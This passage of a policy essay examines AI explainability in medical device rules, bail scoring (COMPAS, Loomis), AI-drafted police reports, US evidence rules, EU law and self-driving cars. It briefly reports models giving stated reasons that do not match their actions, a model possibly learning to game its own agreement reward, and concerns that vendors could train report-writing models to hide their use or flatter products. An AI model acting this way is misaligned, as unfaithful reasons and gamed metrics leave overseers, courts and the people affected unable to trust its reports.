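Software that fails a condition can still reach the market, but FDA regulates it as a device. The fourth condition is therefore a requirement for exemption, not a general ban on opaque models. The law is binding, but the guidance is not.

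FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to see whether the data represent their patients and what clinical studies found. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and gaps, such as missing test results. FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. Most of it concerns data and validation, so a developer could supply much of it without explaining a model's internal computation.

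But general information is not always enough. FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition partly because it doesn't show which key variables influenced a recommendation, adequately disclose its inputs, or give enough detail about its training and test data. FDA says some developers may need usability testing. Such tests can show whether clinicians understand a list of key variables, but not whether the list is faithful to the model.

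The hospital's note-reading model would probably not qualify for the exemption. FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alarm. FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

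Being strict here is sensible, but the Michigan trial casts doubt on the assumption behind the exemption. Clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation may still miss that it is wrong.

### Examining a model like a doctor

For generative AI, FDA is considering an approach closer to the validation argument. A medical chatbot can receive far more questions than anyone could test. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, therefore proposes assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests followed by checks in clinical settings. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

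In the paper, Innolitics lists five kinds of clinical check, from least to most rigorous. The last column below is an assessment of whether each would have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia model.

| Check | What happens | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The model processes data from past patients | No, because those with asthma received intensive treatment |
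| Shadow deployment | The model processes current cases, but doctors don't see its output | No, for the same reason |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Only if one of them plays a patient with asthma |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the model's output on real cases | Probably, if they see that it rates patients with asthma as low-risk |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients while clinicians use the model | Yes, if enough patients with asthma take part, but some may come to harm |

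The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For the pneumonia model, monitoring could have revealed the error through extra deaths among patients with asthma. The readable rule revealed it before any hospital used the model to send patients home.

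## What must police and courts be able to explain?

A defendant who loses bail because of a risk score can contest the decision, and to do so needs the reasons that actually produced it, whereas a patient may be content with a correct diagnosis that nobody can explain. Suppose a court report attributes a high score to two old convictions, and the defendant proves that both belong to someone else. If the model relied on the defendant's age instead, the score stays the same and the defendant has wasted the appeal.

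A plausible explanation that doesn't describe the computation behind an output leads people to dispute the wrong thing. Accuracy tests don't solve this problem, because a low average error rate doesn't tell an individual defendant which fact to challenge.

### COMPAS and a surrogate that used race

COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again. Experts designed it without machine learning, and it isn't a language model. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand COMPAS if the company published the model.

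The calculation uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that typing errors in them seem to be common and have sometimes decided bail outcomes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Defendants who find a mistake can't tell how much it mattered. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

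In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs. Race still had an effect after ProPublica controlled for age and criminal history, and according to Rudin, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the surrogate showed a correlation, not how COMPAS computes its scores, since COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

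A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score is the square of the number of past arrests, and it ignores which group a person belongs to:

| Person | Group | Past arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 9 |

The linear surrogate that fits these scores best is

score ≈ −0.9 + 2.8 × (past arrests) + 1.2 × (1 if in group B)

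The linear explanation adds 1.2 points for belonging to group B, although the model gives both people without arrests the same score. The extra points appear only because a straight line can't fit a squared relationship.

But the outcomes in this example are unequal, since group B averages 4.5 points and group A 0.5. ProPublica's best-known finding was also about outcomes, and it didn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness.

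Knowing the formula wouldn't settle that dispute. A surrogate model or a simple comparison of error rates can be good evidence that a tool treats groups unequally, whatever its mechanism, but it is poor evidence of why one person received a high score.

### Three rules instead of 130 factors

The three-rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list that minimises

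(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data it found the best possible list in under a minute:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
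3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin describes the list as using only age and past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex. The list's rates of false alarms and missed arrests are similar to those of COMPAS. If each defendant has three entries and 1 per cent of entries are wrong, errors would affect about 3 per cent of defendants.

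The list also shows how a post-hoc explanation can mislead someone who wants to appeal. Rule 1 applies to a 19-year-old man with five past offences, so the program predicts an arrest without checking his record. Suppose he receives SHAP scores instead of the rules, and the baseline is a 40-year-old woman with no past offences. If a predicted arrest counts as 1, his past offences score 2/3, and his age and sex score 1/6 each. He might spend months proving that the offences are not his and still get the same prediction, because Rule 1 would still apply.

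The SHAP scores are correct. Five past offences alone are enough to change the prediction for the 40-year-old woman, whereas age and sex change it only together. But he can find what he needs to know in the three rules, not in the scores.

Readable rules can still be unfair. These predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no record. He can't dispute his age or sex, so he would have to argue that courts shouldn't consider them. Because past offences are correlated with race, the rules could also reproduce unequal error rates like those ProPublica found. And they predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

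Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### What the court decided in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk, and the judge referred to them before sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, so he couldn't challenge its scientific validity.

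The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records. It also accepted the use of gender, saying that this made the predictions more accurate.

But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain a score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority offenders.

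The ruling lets defendants contest the inputs but not the computation. Requiring judges to give independent reasons helps, because a higher court can review them, but it doesn't guarantee that those reasons produced the sentence. A judge who has seen a high score may be influenced by it and still write a sound justification that leaves it out, much as language models used hints in their prompts without mentioning them.

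### Police reports drafted by a language model

Language models enter criminal cases through police reports. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) describes products such as Axon's Draft One, in which a program processes the audio from an officer's body camera, a language model writes a first draft of the report, and the officer edits it. According to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026), a small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI for reports, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

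The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks what happens when someone says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. A model's draft might turn this into an agreement or a confession. SHAP scores could show that "yeah" made the model more likely to write "confirmed", but not what the speaker meant. A lawyer would learn more by listening to the recording to check whether a sentence has any basis, and by comparing the model's draft with the officer's final version to see who wrote it.

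In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One did not save its drafts. Once the officer copied the text into the report and closed the window, the draft disappeared. The only record of which words came from the model was then the officer's memory. EFF also pointed out that if the officer had generated several drafts, nobody could tell whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time.

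Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists audit trails and an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so police now seem able to keep the AI's first draft of a report. California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when they use AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report.

Disclosing that police used AI to write a report is of limited use without the AI's draft. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which a judge learned that the officer who arrested a suspect for drunk driving had used an AI tool for the report. The judge found no probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest, and released the suspect. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors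 in Maricopa County, Arizona, have since warned police about AI in written narratives. From a disclosure alone, a judge learns that a model wrote some of the report but not which parts, and so has reason to doubt every sentence equally.

Even complete records have gaps, since audio doesn't capture a nod, for instance. Stanley also warns that companies could train their models to hide the use of their products or make those products look good. Axon, for example, also sells Tasers. Checking for this would require comparing many reports with their recordings.

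Summaries of evidence are harder to check than reports of a single conversation. If each sentence links to its source, a lawyer can quickly check whether the source supports it. But the lawyer may have to read the whole file to find out what the summary omitted.

### Machine output as evidence in US courts

In US federal trials, the test for machine output depends on who presents it. If an expert witness relies on the output, Rule 702 requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply without an expert, such as when the witness merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. Rule 901(b)(9) covers evidence that a process produces an accurate result, but it concerns authenticity and has a much lower threshold. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal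 Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability.

Proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's standards to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The first version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most people who commented thought this too broad, so the committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, allowing other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

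Under the committee's draft note, a court should usually find that a party relying on a model nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert shows how developers trained the system and, for example, validation studies show a low error rate. This is close to the argument for validation in medicine, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the output.

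The note also covers what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. The other side should receive information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Furman's committee still worries that nobody can cross-examine a program, so it advises judges to consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

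None of this is in force. In June 2026, the committee that oversees changes to the federal rules sent the proposal back for more work, according to Proskauer, and LexVisio (2026) reported that experts would discuss it at a meeting on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would also not cover the examples above. Federal evidence rules generally don't apply to bail, sentencing or preliminary hearings, and state courts have their own rules. At a federal trial, an account of what a suspect said is not expert testimony, so the rule probably wouldn't cover an AI-drafted report of it either.

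### What European law requires, and from when

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, these include estimating a person's risk of reoffending, whether the score is used by police, probation officers or criminal courts, and helping police assess a witness's credibility. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is not high-risk unless it links the prediction to identifiable people.

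The examples don't mention software that drafts police reports. The court examples, in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, suggest that the classification depends on how much the software selects and evaluates. Drafting a judgment is high-risk, while transcribing a hearing or building a timeline from the evidence is not. A tool that picks out the key arguments from a transcript may be high-risk.

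The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output. Neither requirement calls for an inherently interpretable model.

Most of these duties are not yet in force, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

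| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Classification, transparency and human oversight for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

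The last row covers systems already on the market before December 2027. If their design changes significantly after that, the duties apply sooner.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whoever uses the system must explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless national or EU law makes an exception (European Commission, *Article 86*). A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a court that treated a score as one factor among many might argue that it owed no explanation.

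Probably no one can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act, including Article 86. If so, someone challenging a police force's existing software might have to wait until 2030.

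### The right to the procedure "actually applied"

Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that the General Data Protection Regulation was unclear about whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The EU Court of Justice largely answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

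The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. A plausible account of a different procedure would not meet that standard. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The *Loomis* court, by contrast, left the formula secret and relied on warnings.

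The judgment doesn't automatically help a criminal defendant, because a separate EU directive governs most data processing by police and criminal courts, and its right of access lacks the wording the court was interpreting. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must likewise enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

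SHAP scores would play a different part under each of these rules:

| Rule | Would SHAP scores be enough? |
|---|---|
| *Loomis* | They are not required, and they couldn't replace the warnings or the judge's own reasons |
| Redraft of Rule 707 | No, because scores for one output don't show how often the system is wrong |
| AI Act, transparency and oversight | They could help users interpret an output, but don't show the system's limits or error rate |
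| AI Act, Article 86 | At most in part, because they can't show what role the output played in the final decision |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Probably not alone, because they divide up a result without describing the procedure |

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement, but Rudin doubts that it is enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a result can differ from person to person. For the 19-year-old with five past offences, no single change would alter the prediction. It would change only if he had a shorter record and were also older or a woman, and the simplest way to explain that is to show him the rules.

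## Can explanations show that a self-driving car is safe?

Some self-driving software now writes a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." Engineers can use these reasons to find out why a car did something. But each reason describes a single moment, and safety depends on how the car behaves over millions of miles, including in situations it has never encountered. Developers therefore need other evidence to show that a car is safe.

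### Driving models that state reasons

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) used one network to turn video into driving commands and another to describe in words what the car was doing and why. They distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internals, from rationalizations, which use only its output. For the introspective kind, they trained the explanation network to focus on the same parts of the image as the driving network, but the words it produced had no effect on the driving.

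A vision-language-action model is a single system that takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. The British company Wayve tested one, LINGO-2, on public roads in 2024. The chip company NVIDIA (2026) released its first open model of this kind, Alpamayo 1, in January. In June it released a larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it promotes as reasoning in a way developers can "inspect, validate and trust".

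A system that produces both a written explanation and the car's path doesn't necessarily use the explanation to choose the path. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs compute both from the same image features, without making the path depend on the text.

### How Alpamayo-R1 ties the reason to the path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes its reason before planning the car's path. The part that computes the path receives both the image information and the reason, and plans about six seconds of driving.

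The model learned from 700,000 video segments paired with short reasons. People wrote some of the reasons, and a language model wrote the rest. To avoid hindsight, the human annotators marked possible causes using only the two seconds of video before a decision. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list, and wrote a reason that mentioned only the causes they had marked.

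Imitating these examples did not ensure that the reason matched the path, so NVIDIA added reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the two. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended actions from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. Another model scores the quality of the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with those in the training data.

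NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Quality of reasons | Agreement of reason and path | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them sound better but match the path less often. Adding the agreement reward fixed the mismatch. However, NVIDIA probably used the same program to give that reward and to measure agreement, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that program.

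### Does the path depend on the reason?

An outside test of a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, gave a much less favourable result. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined 155 scenes in which the model's text described a planned move to the left or right. The model's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them, slightly fewer than expected from a coin toss. For another model, AutoVLA, the path matched the text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection.

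This test may underrate Alpamayo, because some of its stated moves are small nudges around an obstacle. If a car moves half a metre to the right on a road that bends left, its path still ends on the left.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the reasons to see whether the paths changed. When they rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's decision, the path moved 0.64 metres more on average than after a harmless rewording. Blanking out the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. AutoVLA's path changed more when they deleted the text (0.67 metres) than when they changed the decision in it (0.26 metres). AutoVLA's path therefore seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on the text's content.

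In a simulator, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between how well a model's text agrees with its driving and how much the content of that text affects it. Of the three models tested, ORION's text agreed best with its changes of speed. But when the researchers replaced the text with the repeated word "depicts", ORION shortened its planned path by 0.85 metres, about twice as much as with a real text that had accompanied braking. Alpamayo 1.5 agreed with its text less often, but the content clearly affected its driving. When the researchers inserted reasoning about a car ahead, although the road was empty, it had travelled 20 metres less after six seconds. Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator, so it may rely more on text there than on real roads.

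A model's written explanation can match its driving plan even if the text has no influence on the plan. For example, a model that detects a red light may both write "stop" and plan a stop because of the light. As with other written reasons, researchers have to change the text to find out whether it affects the plan.

### Passengers, investigators and safety assessors

A stated reason may reassure a passenger, but nobody in the car has time to judge it. Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to process the images, write a reason of about 40 tokens and plan a path. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about seven seconds to read that reason. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 200 metres in that time and passes the end of the planned path. A driver supervising the car would also have to look away from the road to read.

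A program can be fast enough to check a car's explanations during driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies automatic checks of whether the stated reason and the path agree. These checks could catch a car that announces a stop and then accelerates, but they would pass a car that announces it will continue straight ahead and does so into a closed lane.

Passengers can make better use of general information before they get in. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who thinks companies could earn more trust by being open about the technology's limitations.

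Crash investigators have more time, and they can compare the text with recordings and run the software again. Nguyen and colleagues' simulator experiments show how this could work. Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a suburban road in all four trials, while its text mentioned obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. The original text suggested that the car got stuck because of the nonexistent obstacles, and the result of replacing it supported that explanation.

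Investigators can also remove an object from the images. When Manalu and colleagues did this, the models stopped mentioning the object, but the new paths they chose did not always match the new reasons they gave.

Explanations of a car's past drives aren't enough to decide whether it may go on the road, because they don't cover situations that haven't happened yet. Good answers to questions about driving aren't enough either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the planned paths.

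### What goes into a safety case

Developers following UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, must produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Developers break a broad claim into narrower ones and provide evidence for each, and independent assessors look for gaps. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark.

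For closed lanes, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises cones, barriers and signs | Tests on labelled recordings, including at night and in rain |
| It treats the lane behind them as closed | Simulations and trials on a test track |
| It stops safely or gets help if it is unsure | Tests with blocked cameras and confusing layouts |
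| It rarely enters closures after launch | Records of every entry, including those without a crash |

Stated reasons could support the second claim only if the developer has shown that they affect the path. A separate safety system may be stronger evidence. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA pairs its AI driving system with a conventional system that runs in parallel. If the conventional system can reliably block a dangerous path, it matters less why the AI chose that path.

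Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. It left the drivable area in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a version that did not write reasons. Writing reasons may therefore improve driving even if nobody reads them.

But the 75 scenarios cover only 25 minutes of driving, and the other road users followed recorded paths without reacting to the car. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path, to avoid errors caused by unrealistic images. US freeway lanes are about 3.7 metres wide, so the results would exclude events in which the car had wrongly moved over by two lanes.

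### How many miles are enough?

Crash rates on real roads avoid the problems of simulation, but researchers can't calculate them without knowing how far the cars have driven. US companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the vehicles' mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that this makes it impossible to know how often most companies' vehicles crash. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

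Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 841 / 0.82 = 1,026 crashes, and Waymo had about 185. Random variation in a count of 185 is about 27 either way at 95 per cent confidence, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 per cent. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although the estimate for human drivers has its own errors.

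IIHS's study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference in crash rates. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

Deaths are much rarer. US drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles per fatal crash. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, the probability of no fatal crash in *N* million miles would be

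P(none) = *e*^(−*N*/100)

Human drivers with an average rate of fatal crashes would have a 6.7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without one, so even if the fleet had no fatal crashes over that distance, it would fall just short of the usual 5 per cent standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below the human average, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles with no fatal crashes, about 474 million with one, or about 630 million with two.

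These figures assume that the fleet stays the same. Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence of the current version's safety. Restarting the count after every update would make it almost impossible to complete, which is one reason a safety case can't rely on mileage alone.

### What Waymo's averages missed

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

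Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not affect its crash statistics. But a car may enter road closures many times without hitting anyone and later hit a road worker.

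Waymo's passenger service on freeways was also fairly new. The company had tested driverless technology on freeways for years but did not offer freeway trips in California until November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. According to Waymo's safety page, its comparison is with human drivers on surface streets, so it is little help in judging freeway driving.

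Even if the cars had crashed in closures, the average would barely have changed. Suppose one mile in a thousand ran through a construction zone and Waymo's cars had ten times the human rate of injury crashes there. In 271,000 such miles, human drivers would have about one injury crash and Waymo's cars about ten, which would reduce Waymo's overall advantage only from 82 to about 81 per cent. An average can also hide differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in IIHS's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco.

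### Would an explanation have revealed the problem?

If Waymo's cars had produced written reasons like Alpamayo's, those reasons might have resembled an example from NVIDIA. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 missed the barriers at a construction site. The text it generated described the car as following a red car on a wet road in "a straightforward driving scenario". A reader would have to compare the text with the video to find the omission, and the video already shows the barriers.

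After the incidents in May, faithful reasons could have helped engineers choose a repair. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better detection, while one that recognises the closure and enters anyway has a fault in its planning. Engineers would still have had to test the repair at many different closures, because an accurate account of one failure doesn't show that the car will handle the next layout safely.

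Before the first incident, someone could have found the problem from the car's reasons only by testing the car at a freeway closure, in simulation or with a safety driver. The car's path in that test would also have shown the problem. California's condition for lifting the ban is also about behavior, since Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
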